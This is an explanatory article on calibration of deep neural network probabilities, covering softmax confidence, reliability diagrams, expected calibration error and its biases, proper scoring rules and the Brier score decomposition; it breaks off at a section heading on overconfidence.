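# Calibrated Probabilities in Deep Learning: Whether a Network's Confidence Matches Its Accuracy, and Why It Does Not Explain the Decision

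## What a calibrated probability is and where the claim comes from

A forecaster or model is calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often the events happen. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster uses. The idea comes from weather forecasting and statistics. In machine learning, it mostly concerns neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights that developers tune on examples. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of these weights for tasks such as recognising speech, spotting pedestrians or diagnosing disease from a scan. These networks usually attach a probability to each answer. Many people take that probability as the chance that the answer is right, and some also use it to help them understand the decision.

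### From raw scores to a confidence

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Take one that sorts chest X-rays into "healthy", "pneumonia" and "other disease". The last layer of the network produces one raw score for each class, and the name for such a score is a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so it cannot serve as a probability as it stands. The softmax function turns the list of logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total:

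probability of class k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. Suppose the three logits for an X-ray are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to about 11.21, and the probabilities come out at 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that largest probability, in this case 0.66. (With only two classes a single logit is enough, and a simpler function, the sigmoid, does the same job.)

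Softmax guarantees that the numbers are positive and sum to one, even for a network with random weights that has not been trained on any X-rays. So nobody can tell from the formula whether the 0.66 corresponds to anything in the world.

### The definition

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state what it would take. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

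P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where the vertical bar means "given that". Their illustration is a set of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. In practice the count will wobble: if each of the 100 answers independently had an 80% chance of being right, the standard deviation would be 4, so 77 or 84 correct answers would be no evidence of a fault.

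Calibration requires confidence to match accuracy for every p, not only on average. If a classifier gives half its answers with confidence 0.9 and half with confidence 0.7, and is right on 80% of each half, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.8. It is still not calibrated, because it would have to be right on 90% of the first half and 70% of the second.

The probability in the formula is taken over a whole population of inputs and their true labels, so a classifier that is calibrated for one population might not be for another. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* stresses that calibration concerns average behaviour over all the inputs that receive the same predicted probability, and guarantees nothing about any one of them.

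Guo and colleagues add that no real classifier meets the condition exactly, and that its left-hand side cannot be computed from a finite sample. Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two predictions have the same confidence. Anyone checking calibration therefore has to group predictions with similar confidence and accept an approximation.

### Calibration of the top answer, of each class, and of the whole list

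The formula above covers only the answer the classifier chose. Most of the deep learning literature uses this form, which is the weakest in common use. A stricter form applies to each class separately. Of all the inputs for which the classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 0.2, including those where it chose another answer, 20% should be pneumonia. The same should hold for every other class and every other probability.

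A classifier's top answers can be calibrated overall without being calibrated for each class. Suppose a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs answers "cat" 100 times and "dog" 100 times, always with a confidence of 0.8. It is right on 90 of the "cat" answers and 70 of the "dog" answers. In total, 160 of its 200 answers are correct, which is exactly 80%, so its top answers are calibrated. But a user who receives the answer "dog" at 0.8 should expect it to be right only 70% of the time. Flach's tutorial on calibration describes the general pattern, in which a classifier may be overconfident for one class and underconfident for the other. This difference matters when the classes are diseases that call for different treatments.

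The strictest form of calibration applies to the whole list of probabilities. Among all inputs that receive the list 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, the three classes should occur in those proportions. This adds to the per-class requirement only when there are three or more classes, since with two, one probability fixes the other. Suppose the X-ray classifier gives one group of scans the list 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and another group of the same size the list 0.5, 0.2, 0.3. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second are healthy, checking "healthy" at 0.5 pools the two groups and gives 50%, which hides the error. Only a check on whole lists reveals it, and one can construct cases where errors cancel like this in every class at once.

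The stricter forms are also harder to verify, because each distinct list of probabilities needs enough labelled cases. This is probably one reason researchers so often check only the top answer. When a network is called "calibrated" without qualification, the word usually refers only to the top answer.

### The forecaster who always announces the average

Calibration is easy to confuse with accuracy and discrimination. Accuracy is the share of a classifier's answers that are right. Discrimination is how well a score separates cases where an event occurs from cases where it does not. A classifier that is right only 55% of the time is calibrated if its stated confidence matches that rate, and one that is right 95% of the time is miscalibrated if it always states 99% confidence.

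The standard example of calibration without discrimination is a weather forecaster with no skill. Where it rains on 30% of days, he announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. He is perfectly calibrated, because he never gives another figure and in the long run it does rain on 30% of days. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), mentions him to explain why calibration alone does not make forecasts good, and DeGroot and Fienberg, in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983), call him "well-calibrated but clearly useless". They contrast him with a forecaster who says only 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are calibrated, but the second has more of what DeGroot and Fienberg call refinement. Roughly, the better of two calibrated forecasters is the one who can move his probabilities closer to 0% or 100% and stay calibrated.

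In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) scored ten forecasts of rain or no rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The score is the squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, summed over the two outcomes and averaged over the ten forecasts, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, the best possible score for an unchanging forecast on those occasions. That constant forecast matches the observed frequency exactly, but it scores much worse because it doesn't distinguish the occasions when it rained from those when it didn't.

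A network that classifies half of its images correctly and assigns a confidence of 0.5 to every image is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user identify the images it misclassified.

### Where the claim comes from

Brier worked at the United States Weather Bureau. Forecasters who knew how their superiors would score them had a reason to hedge, or "play the system", by announcing something other than what they expected, and he wanted a score that removed that reason. In the same paper, he compared stated probabilities with observed frequencies over a longer series of forecasts. He found that the two were related but that the forecaster should adjust his scale. He also warned that even a good match would not show how useful the forecasts were, because that also depended on how often the forecaster gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. He reported that some colleagues who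 tried his score were disillusioned to find how seldom they could forecast rain with much confidence.

According to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, the US National Weather Service issued rain probabilities to the public nationwide from 1965, which gave researchers very large sets of forecasts to check. Dawid cites 1977 work by Murphy and Winkler, which found that experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated. Their situation was favourable because they forecast the same kind of event day after day and learned the outcome within a day.

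Dawid proved a theorem about a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who takes account, each day, of everything that has happened so far. Whatever his record up to now, such a forecaster must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run. Dawid thought this was a problem for the theory, since real forecasters are rarely well calibrated and no sensible one would be so sure of himself. Probabilities can obey the laws of probability without being calibrated, so checking calibration requires comparing them with outcomes.

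The idea was applied to neural networks around 1990, largely by people working on speech and handwriting. A system that reads a string of characters does better if it has a probability for each candidate, including the runners-up, because it can then weigh them against the context. Bridle (1990), in *Probabilistic Interpretation of Feedforward Classification Network Outputs*, aimed to treat a network's outputs as the probabilities of the classes given the input. He proposed using softmax and training the network with a score meant for probabilities instead of squared error.

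Denker and LeCun took a different route in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*. Their network for recognising handwritten digits had ten outputs, which need not be positive or sum to one. They tried building softmax into the training but ran into "numerous difficulties". So they left the network as it was and ran it on a separate set of labelled images, which they named the "calibration" dataset, recording where in the space of outputs the images of each digit landed. The zeros and ones fell into clusters with few stragglers, while the threes and fives were very hard to separate. They could then estimate the probability of each digit for a new image from the labelled images that had landed nearby. This method links probabilities to observed frequencies by counting, whereas Bridle's relies on training to produce that link.

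A third line of work gave a theoretical reason to hope that a network's confidence would match its accuracy. Richard and Lippmann argued in 1991 that a network trained to classify approximates the Bayesian class probabilities, the actual probability of each class given the input. *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network* notes that their proofs covered unconstrained outputs but not softmax outputs, which are now the usual kind. Such results also describe what a flexible enough network would learn with enough data, so they do not establish how close any particular trained network comes to those probabilities.

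*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) is the best-known test of calibration across learning methods. Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2005) had presented early results under the same title to the American Meteorological Society that January, so the work was still connected to weather forecasting. The full paper compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems, including two medical datasets and one from particle physics. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained every model on 4,000 cases and sorted its predictions on new cases into ten groups by predicted probability. For each group, they plotted the fraction of cases that were positive against the average prediction. On this plot, called a reliability diagram, a calibrated model lies along the diagonal.

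Several methods deviated from the diagonal, each in a characteristic way. Boosted trees, which add up many decision trees, gave predictions too far from 0 and 1. Naive Bayes, which treats every feature of the input as independent evidence, gave predictions too close to 0 and 1. The neural networks followed the diagonal closely. Correcting their probabilities afterwards seemed to help a little on only one of the eight problems and, if anything, did slight harm on the others.

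This is good evidence for a fairly narrow conclusion. The plots show the best-calibrated model for each problem and method, so they make every method look somewhat better than it is. But in a separate comparison, where Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana chose models by their overall performance, neural networks were again among the best before any correction. The setting limits the conclusion more. All the problems had two classes, no input had more than a couple of hundred features, and a network trained on 4,000 cases is very different from one that sorts photographs into a hundred categories. Twelve years later Guo and colleagues reported, "with great surprise", that modern networks were no longer well calibrated and that their confidence tended to exceed their accuracy.

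### Two claims

Guo and colleagues went beyond frequencies when they wrote that "calibrated confidence estimates are also important for model interpretability." They reasoned that people have a natural feel for probabilities, and that a good estimate gives users one more reason to trust a network whose decisions are often hard to interpret. The passage contains two claims that need different support.

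One claim is that the number matches observed frequencies. Anyone with enough labelled cases can test this by counting, and if the number doesn't match, it may be possible to correct it. The other claim is that the number makes the decision understandable. Counting cannot establish this if understanding a decision requires an explanation of what in the input and the model produced it and what would have changed it. The constant forecaster shows that the first claim can be true when the second is false. His 30% is perfectly calibrated, but he arrives at it without looking at the sky, so it doesn't explain why tomorrow should be wet or dry.

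## How calibration is measured

Most researchers check calibration by drawing a reliability diagram and summarizing it as one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). The ECE depends not only on the classifier's calibration but also on the number of cases and how the researcher grouped them, so a well-calibrated classifier and a poorly calibrated one can have the same ECE.

### Building a reliability diagram

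To measure calibration, a researcher uses held-out data, meaning labelled examples not used in training. The classifier gives an answer and a confidence for each example, and the label shows whether the answer was right. The researcher divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, called bins, and puts each prediction in the bin that contains its confidence. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, and 15 such bins later became the most common choice. The researcher then calculates the share of right answers and the average confidence in each bin.

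The diagram usually shows each bin as a bar whose height is the bin's accuracy. A bar whose top is below the diagonal indicates overconfidence in that range, and one whose top is above it indicates underconfidence.

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, which fall into three bins:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
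| 500 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 |

All three bars stop short of the diagonal, so this classifier is overconfident in every bin. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so they print a histogram of the confidences next to it. From the diagram alone, a reader would not know that half of this classifier's predictions are in the top bin.

### From the diagram to one number

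Naeini and colleagues introduced ECE in 2015. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = (n_1/n) × |acc_1 − conf_1| + … + (n_M/n) × |acc_M − conf_M|

M is the number of bins, n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, and acc_m and conf_m are the accuracy and average confidence in bin m. For the classifier in the table, this gives 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.075.

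The maximum calibration error, from the same 2015 paper, is the largest gap in any bin:

maximum calibration error = the largest of |acc_1 − conf_1|, …, |acc_M − conf_M|

The maximum calibration error in the example is 0.10. Guo and colleagues suggest this measure for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. However, a few predictions can change it a lot. If the classifier made four more predictions at a confidence of 0.35 and got three right, the gap in that new bin would be 0.40. The maximum calibration error would quadruple, while the ECE would only rise from 0.075 to 0.076.

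Both measures drop the sign of the gap, so unlike the diagram, they don't show whether to adjust the stated confidence up or down.

### Errors that cancel within a bin

Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.55 and is right on 65 of them, and gives another 100 at 0.65 and is right on 55. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.10 in each group. But if one bin covers everything from 0.5 to 0.7, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so the bin shows no gap.

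Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data the binned error is never larger than the true error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when every distinct confidence value counts as its own group. They also show that for any choice of bins there are data on which the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 0.49, out of a maximum of 1.

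This worst case is artificial, so Kumar and colleagues also tested a real network. They took a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, applied a standard correction to its confidence, and measured the remaining error on 25,000 images with different numbers of bins. They squared the gaps before averaging and took the square root at the end, so their figures are not quite ECEs, but they report the same pattern for ECE. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins. They conclude that earlier papers had reported corrected networks as better calibrated than they were. That seems right, but the size of the effect is less certain, because using more bins leaves fewer images in each, which inflates the measured error.

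### Error that comes from chance

If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 25 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, on average 20 will be right, but a given sample might have 18 or 23. The average distance between the observed accuracy and 0.8 is about 0.06. Since ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, these chance deviations don't cancel across bins. The same classifier would have an ECE of about 0.06 if each bin held 25 such predictions. Halving this value takes four times as many predictions per bin.

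Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the effect by simulation. They generated predictions whose confidences were distributed like those of a real image classifier and whose accuracy matched the confidence exactly, so the true error was zero. They computed the binned error a million times on samples of 200 with the usual 15 bins, and the measured error was systematically large. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so the standard measure is least reliable for the models researchers are trying to produce.

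An ECE above zero is therefore not evidence of miscalibration by itself. It has to be compared with the ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would get by chance, given the same confidences and the same number of cases. For the 1,000 predictions in the table, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.014, well below the measured 0.075. Smaller errors take a lot of data to detect. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a test of this kind, with a 5% rate of false alarms, on confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test needed more than 10,000 cases to detect a miscalibration of 2%, and with fewer than 500 it could reliably detect only miscalibration above 10%. Someone who checks a diagnostic network on 300 scans and finds no significant miscalibration has therefore ruled out only very large errors.

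### Better estimates from the same bins

Image classifiers often give most of their answers with a confidence close to 1, so equal-width bins put most predictions in the top bin and leave few in the others. A simple improvement is to use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins gave less biased estimates with every binned measure they tried.

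Another improvement is to subtract the part of the gap that chance would produce. Meteorologists proposed this in 2012, and Kumar and colleagues analysed it for machine learning. It works on squared gaps. For a bin with n_m predictions that share the same confidence, the corrected squared gap is

(acc_m − conf_m)² − acc_m × (1 − acc_m) / (n_m − 1)

Suppose 18 of the 25 predictions at 0.8 are right, an accuracy of 0.72. The squared gap is 0.0064, the correction is 0.72 × 0.28 / 24 = 0.0084, and the result is −0.002. A negative value means that the gap is no larger than one would expect from chance. For a calibrated classifier, the corrected values average zero over many samples. Kumar and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate also needs much less data. The number of cases needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to the number of bins with the ordinary estimate, but only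 to its square root with the corrected one. Going from 1 bin to 100 multiplies the requirement by about 100 with the ordinary estimate and about 10 with the corrected one.

Roelofs and colleagues added an estimate in which they use the data to set the number of bins, on the assumption that accuracy should rise with confidence. They start with two bins and add more until some bin has a lower accuracy than the bin below it, which they take as a sign that the bins have become too small. This estimate was less biased than the debiased one for simulated models with realistic errors, but more biased for perfectly calibrated models. Both did better than ordinary ECE.

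These differences can change which correction method a developer chooses. For ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues checked which of three correction methods scored best under each measure, and compared the results with those from their most careful estimate of the true error. The ordinary binned measure agreed with that estimate on the best method for three of the ten networks, and their own measure agreed for seven. The estimate relies on fitted curves rather than a known truth, and ten networks is a small sample, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

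### When the number of bins decides the result

Binning tends to make the estimated calibration error too low, while small samples tend to make it too high, and the balance between these biases depends on the number of bins. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared image classifiers from one family after temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data. The classifiers' ECE had an almost linear relation to their error rate, but whether the more accurate ones appeared better or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins.

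They attribute this to chance error, which is larger for less accurate models. In a bin of 25 cases from a calibrated classifier, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.035 if the accuracy is 0.95, and about 0.08 if it is 0.60. Using more bins leaves fewer cases in each, which adds more spurious error to weaker classifiers than to stronger ones. This can distort findings that calibration gets better or worse as networks become more accurate. Minderer and colleagues used 100 equal-mass bins for their main results and checked that the results held under other variants of ECE.

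Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, computed 102 calibration measurements for 117,702 image networks. Most of the measures ranked the networks in a similar order, despite the theoretical objections to ECE. This gives some support to comparisons between uncorrected networks, whose errors are often large. After temperature scaling, however, ECE depended heavily on the number of bins. It doubled when they used 100 bins and rose fivefold with 500, and the ranking of networks at 500 bins was almost unrelated to the ranking at 100. They recommend reporting the ECE of corrected networks at several bin counts.

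They also found an exception to the advice to use equal-mass bins. When they measured calibration for each class separately on a reduced version of ImageNet, the equal-mass measure ranked networks in roughly the opposite order to the other measures. They suggest this happened because equal-mass bins can cover a wide range of uncertain predictions while giving a lot of weight to tiny probabilities. With many classes, nearly all the probabilities a network assigns to any one class are tiny.

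### Small changes in scores

A more basic problem is that a small change in confidence can greatly change the ECE when scores lie close together on either side of a bin edge. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.799, of which 90 are right, and 100 answers at 0.801, of which 70 are right. A bin edge at 0.80 puts the two groups in different bins, each with a gap of 0.101 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.101. If the second group's confidence is lowered by 0.002, all 200 predictions fall in the same bin at 0.799, their accuracy is 0.80, and the ECE drops to 0.001.

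The jump comes from the definition of the error, so moving the bin edge would not remove it. Even with no bins and unlimited data, the true error jumps in the same way, because the two groups count separately whenever their scores differ at all.

In *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022), Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran defined the distance from calibration as the smallest average change to the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example, setting all 200 confidences to 0.80 would do this, changing each by 0.001. The distance is therefore at most 0.001, both before and after the scores moved. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives as an advantage over ECE that the distance changes continuously with the predictions.

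The distance is hard to compute directly because it depends on the inputs as well as the confidences and labels. Błasiok and colleagues therefore looked for measures that need only the confidences and labels. They call such a measure consistent if it tracks the distance within fixed mathematical bounds, so that it is small when the predictions are nearly calibrated and large when they are far from calibrated. ECE and the usual binned measures are not consistent.

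One measure that passes is the smooth calibration error. For each prediction, it subtracts the confidence from the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and multiplies the difference by a weight between −1 and 1, then averages the results. The weight may depend on the confidence but cannot change by more than the confidence does. The smooth calibration error is the largest average that any such weighting can produce. ECE in effect allows any weights, so it can give +1 to the group at 0.799 and −1 to the group at 0.801, and their opposite errors add up. In the smooth calibration error, the two weights can differ by at most 0.002, so the errors nearly cancel and the result is about 0.0001.

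Błasiok and colleagues recommend two other consistent measures for practical use, Laplace kernel calibration and interval calibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that interval calibration has an undulating shape that may limit its use.

The reliability diagram also has a smooth version. In a method by Błasiok and Nakkiran, each prediction contributes to the estimated accuracy at all nearby confidences, with more weight at closer ones, so the bars become a curve. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) drew both versions for the same predictions and found that they mostly agreed. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) keeps ECE but first adds a little random noise to the logits, which removes the jumps. The user still has to choose the amount of noise. With more noise, the estimate needs less data to become stable, but it also blurs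 differences between nearby scores, much as wider bins would.

### Whether a measure can be tested and used

The ECE of 0.10 in the last example reflects miscalibration that can do real harm, even though the distance from calibration is only 0.001. Suppose a doctor acts on the classifier's answer only when its confidence is above 0.80. She would act on the group at 0.801, where 70% of the answers are right, and hold back on the group at 0.799, where 90% are.

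*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) restates this conflict as two requirements. A measure is testable if a finite sample can show whether a given model's error is below a chosen threshold. It is actionable if a small error guarantees that people who base decisions on the probabilities will do almost as well as they could have. ECE is testable only for models that give one fixed probability over each range of inputs. That rules out logistic regression, a standard classifier whose output varies smoothly, and, by the same reasoning, ordinary softmax outputs. The distance from calibration is testable, but the doctor's case shows why a small distance doesn't protect someone who uses a sharp cutoff.

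The same paper studies a compromise, the cutoff calibration error. For any interval of confidences, it adds up the differences between outcome and confidence for the predictions in that interval and divides by the total number of predictions. The error is the largest absolute value of this result over all intervals. For the doctor, half of the predictions fall in the interval above 0.80, and their average gap is 0.101, so the cutoff calibration error is about 0.05. This measure is testable and detects her problem.

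Stronger guarantees come with less precision. According to *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026), the smooth calibration error becomes actionable only after taking its square root, so a value of 0.0001 gives a guarantee on the order of 0.01. This holds even if users may choose any rule for turning probabilities into actions, and a sharp cutoff may not be a suitable rule. The cutoff calibration error also needs a correction to cover every kind of decision, and its precision then improves more slowly with the amount of data. Ignoring constants, 10,000 cases would give a precision of about 0.05 instead of 0.01. The paper proposes a new measure and proves that it is testable, actionable and consistent. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) claims that another measure, based on ranking, is testable and actionable. Both proposals are too recent to know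 whether practitioners will adopt them.

### Whether a forecaster can game the measure

Forecasters can easily game calibration measures, as Brier feared. Suppose that over 100 days the true chance of rain is 5% on ten days, 15% on another ten, and so on up to 95%. An ideal forecaster who knows and announces these chances has ten groups of ten days. Because the groups are small, random variation gives him an ECE of about 0.10. A forecaster who announces 50% every day has one group of 100 days and an ECE of about 0.03, so he appears better calibrated than the ideal forecaster.

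*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that this is a general pattern. On any set of outcomes, a forecaster who always predicts the observed average gets an error no higher than an honest forecaster's, and often a lower one. The result holds for ECE, the smooth calibration error and the distance from calibration at any sample size. The paper also constructs a measure without this flaw.

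Forecasters who learn the outcome each day can also improve their calibration scores by misreporting what they believe. If it has rained on six of the ten days when someone announced 50%, he can repair his record by announcing 50% on a few days when he expects it to stay dry. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) call a measure truthful if honest forecasts minimise the expected penalty or come close to doing so. They found that all existing measures for this sequential setting were far from truthful. In some simple situations, a dishonest forecaster could get a penalty of zero or nearly zero, while an honest forecaster's penalty kept growing with the number of days. They propose counting only a random selection of the days, so that forecasters cannot rely on one error to cancel another. An honest forecaster's expected penalty is then within a constant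 factor of the lowest possible. But *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) found that, even with random selection, U-calibration, a measure designed to protect decision-makers, still rewards forecasters who exaggerate their uncertainty.

Developers who choose among networks and training methods by calibration error alone will tend to favour networks whose confidence varies less than it should.

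### Proper scoring rules

There is an older way to reward honest probabilities. A scoring rule is a penalty that depends on the stated probability and on what happened. It is proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. (Strictly proper means that no other statement does equally well.)

The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected score works out as

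q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The second term is outside the forecaster's control, and the first is zero only when p equals q. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, announcing 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, and announcing either 0.5 or 0.9 has one of 0.25. (Brier's own version also counts the opposite outcome, which doubles all of these figures.)

Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y instead of its square, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.7 would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for announcing 0.7 and 0.30 for announcing 1.0, so the rule would encourage forecasters to exaggerate.

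Log loss, the other common proper scoring rule, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11, and one who gives it 0.01 scores 4.6. Log loss has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can dominate the average, whereas the Brier score of a single yes-or-no prediction never exceeds 1. Log loss is also the usual training objective for classifiers, where it is called cross-entropy.

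For the 100 days of rain forecasts, the honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.17, and the colleague who always announces 50% has one of 0.25. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score correctly ranks the honest forecaster as better, and it needs no bins.

### Splitting the Brier score

The drawback of a proper score is that it mixes calibration with other things. Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them. Group the predictions by their stated probability, and write p_k for the probability in group k, f_k for the frequency of the event in that group, n_k for the size of the group, and f for the frequency over all n cases. Then the Brier score equals calibration error minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where

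calibration error = the sum of (n_k/n) × (p_k − f_k)²

discrimination = the sum of (n_k/n) × (f_k − f)²

uncertainty = f × (1 − f)

The calibration term is similar to ECE, but it squares the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency in each group instead of taking its absolute value. The discrimination term, which meteorologists call resolution, is large when the event is much more frequent in some groups than in others. The uncertainty term depends only on how common the event is, so no forecaster can reduce it, though perfect discrimination would offset it completely.

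For the classifier in the table, the event being predicted is a right answer, which has an overall frequency of 0.77. If every prediction has exactly the average confidence of its bin, the calibration error is 0.006, the discrimination is 0.020 and the uncertainty is 0.177, for a Brier score of 0.163. A classifier that was right equally often and always stated 0.77 would be perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would be 0.177. By this score, the overconfident classifier in the table is more useful, because its confidence separates answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely.

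Calibration error makes up less than 4% of the overconfident classifier's Brier score here, so a lower Brier score is weak evidence of better calibration. When the event being predicted is that the classifier answers correctly, the uncertainty term also changes with the classifier's accuracy, which makes two classifiers even harder to compare. Minderer and colleagues found that the Brier score and log loss were both highly correlated with the error rate, and the remaining differences between networks became clear only after they removed that correlation statistically.

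Conversely, ECE can improve while discrimination gets worse. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) describes a tumour classifier that is right on 70% of its "malignant" answers and 80% of its "benign" ones. Assigning a confidence of 0.7 to every "malignant" answer and 0.8 to every "benign" one makes the classifier well calibrated without changing its accuracy, but a doctor can then no longer tell a clear "malignant" from a doubtful one.

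Hebbalaguppe and colleagues argue that a better classifier can improve both calibration and discrimination. They say Murphy's formula, which some earlier authors had read as proof of a trade-off between the two, implies one only if the total score stays fixed. They took ten existing methods and added to each a training step meant to increase discrimination. On a set of photographs with very uneven class sizes, discrimination improved in all ten cases and ECE fell in eight, but in one of the other two ECE rose from 6% to 19%.

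It therefore makes sense to report a measure of discrimination alongside any calibration error. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) makes a similar point about smooth reliability diagrams, which don't show how sharp the predictions are. This made it hard to compare two correction methods that differed in sharpness.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

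Every measure so far treats the label as the truth. In many tasks the labels are human judgements, and people disagree. Developers usually settle disagreements by majority vote. Suppose 70% of dermatologists would call the skin lesion in each of 100 photographs malignant. A majority vote would label all 100 malignant, so a classifier that predicts "malignant" with 0.7 confidence for each would be right every time and look badly underconfident. If each label came from one dermatologist picked at random instead, the same classifier would be right 70% of the time and perfectly calibrated.

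Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, compare these two standards. Their "voted-label" ECE uses the majority vote. Their "true-label" ECE uses a label drawn at random from the annotators' opinions on each case, and is averaged over 100 such draws. They first tried both on artificial data with three clusters of points, where annotators agreed on the outer clusters and split 70 to 30 on the middle one. Temperature scaling fitted to the voted labels raised the network's confidence. It lowered the voted-label ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the true-label ECE from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other standard corrections had almost the same result.

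Tao and colleagues propose fitting the correction to the spread of annotators' opinions with a proper scoring rule. When they had all the opinions, their best method reduced the true-label ECE by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. A version of temperature scaling that used one randomly chosen opinion per example did as well as one that used the full spread, which lowers the cost of annotation. The evidence is stronger for everyday images and sentences than for medicine. They had real human disagreement for a set of small photographs and a set of sentence pairs, but for the two sets of skin images they simulated the annotators from assumptions about which conditions dermatologists confuse.

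The name "true label" is also too strong in some cases. A biopsy can often settle whether a lesion is malignant, and then the share of dermatologists who called it malignant is only an estimate, which may itself be miscalibrated. Using the spread of opinions is easier to justify when there is no further fact to find, such as whether one sentence implies another in ordinary usage. Baan and colleagues, whose work the 2026 paper discusses, go further and argue that ECE is not well defined when annotators genuinely disagree, because there is no single correct label to compare with. Tao and colleagues keep ECE as a practical measure of the overconfidence a user would experience, and also report the Brier score and log loss against the full spread of opinions.

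## Why networks come out calibrated or overconfident

Developers usually train a network to reduce log loss, also called cross-entropy, and good calibration is at best a by-product. Whether the network ends up well calibrated depends largely on how closely its performance on its training examples matches its performance on new ones, and on what else the developers add to the training.

### The training loss

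Training changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average log loss over a small batch of examples. For a single example, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit of class k is

p_k − y_k

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Each step therefore pushes the correct class's logit up and the others down, and the push weakens as the probabilities approach the labels.

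Suppose the training data contain many scans that the network cannot tell apart, and 70% of them show pneumonia. During training, the scans with pneumonia push the predicted probability of pneumonia up and the others push it down, and the pushes balance at 0.7. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so for every such group of inputs, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true class frequencies. A network that could represent any function, trained on unlimited data until it reached the minimum, would output the true class probabilities and so be calibrated.

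No real network meets these conditions. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that limiting the choice of functions can spoil calibration even with unlimited data. Its example uses logistic regression on a single feature x. Half of the cases are negative, spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive case is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

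Logistic regression can only produce a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest log loss rises steadily through the overlap, and at x = 0.9 it gives a probability of about 0.79, although only half the cases there are positive. Logistic regression can also produce a flat line at 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss because it doesn't separate the two classes at all.

### How confidence outruns accuracy

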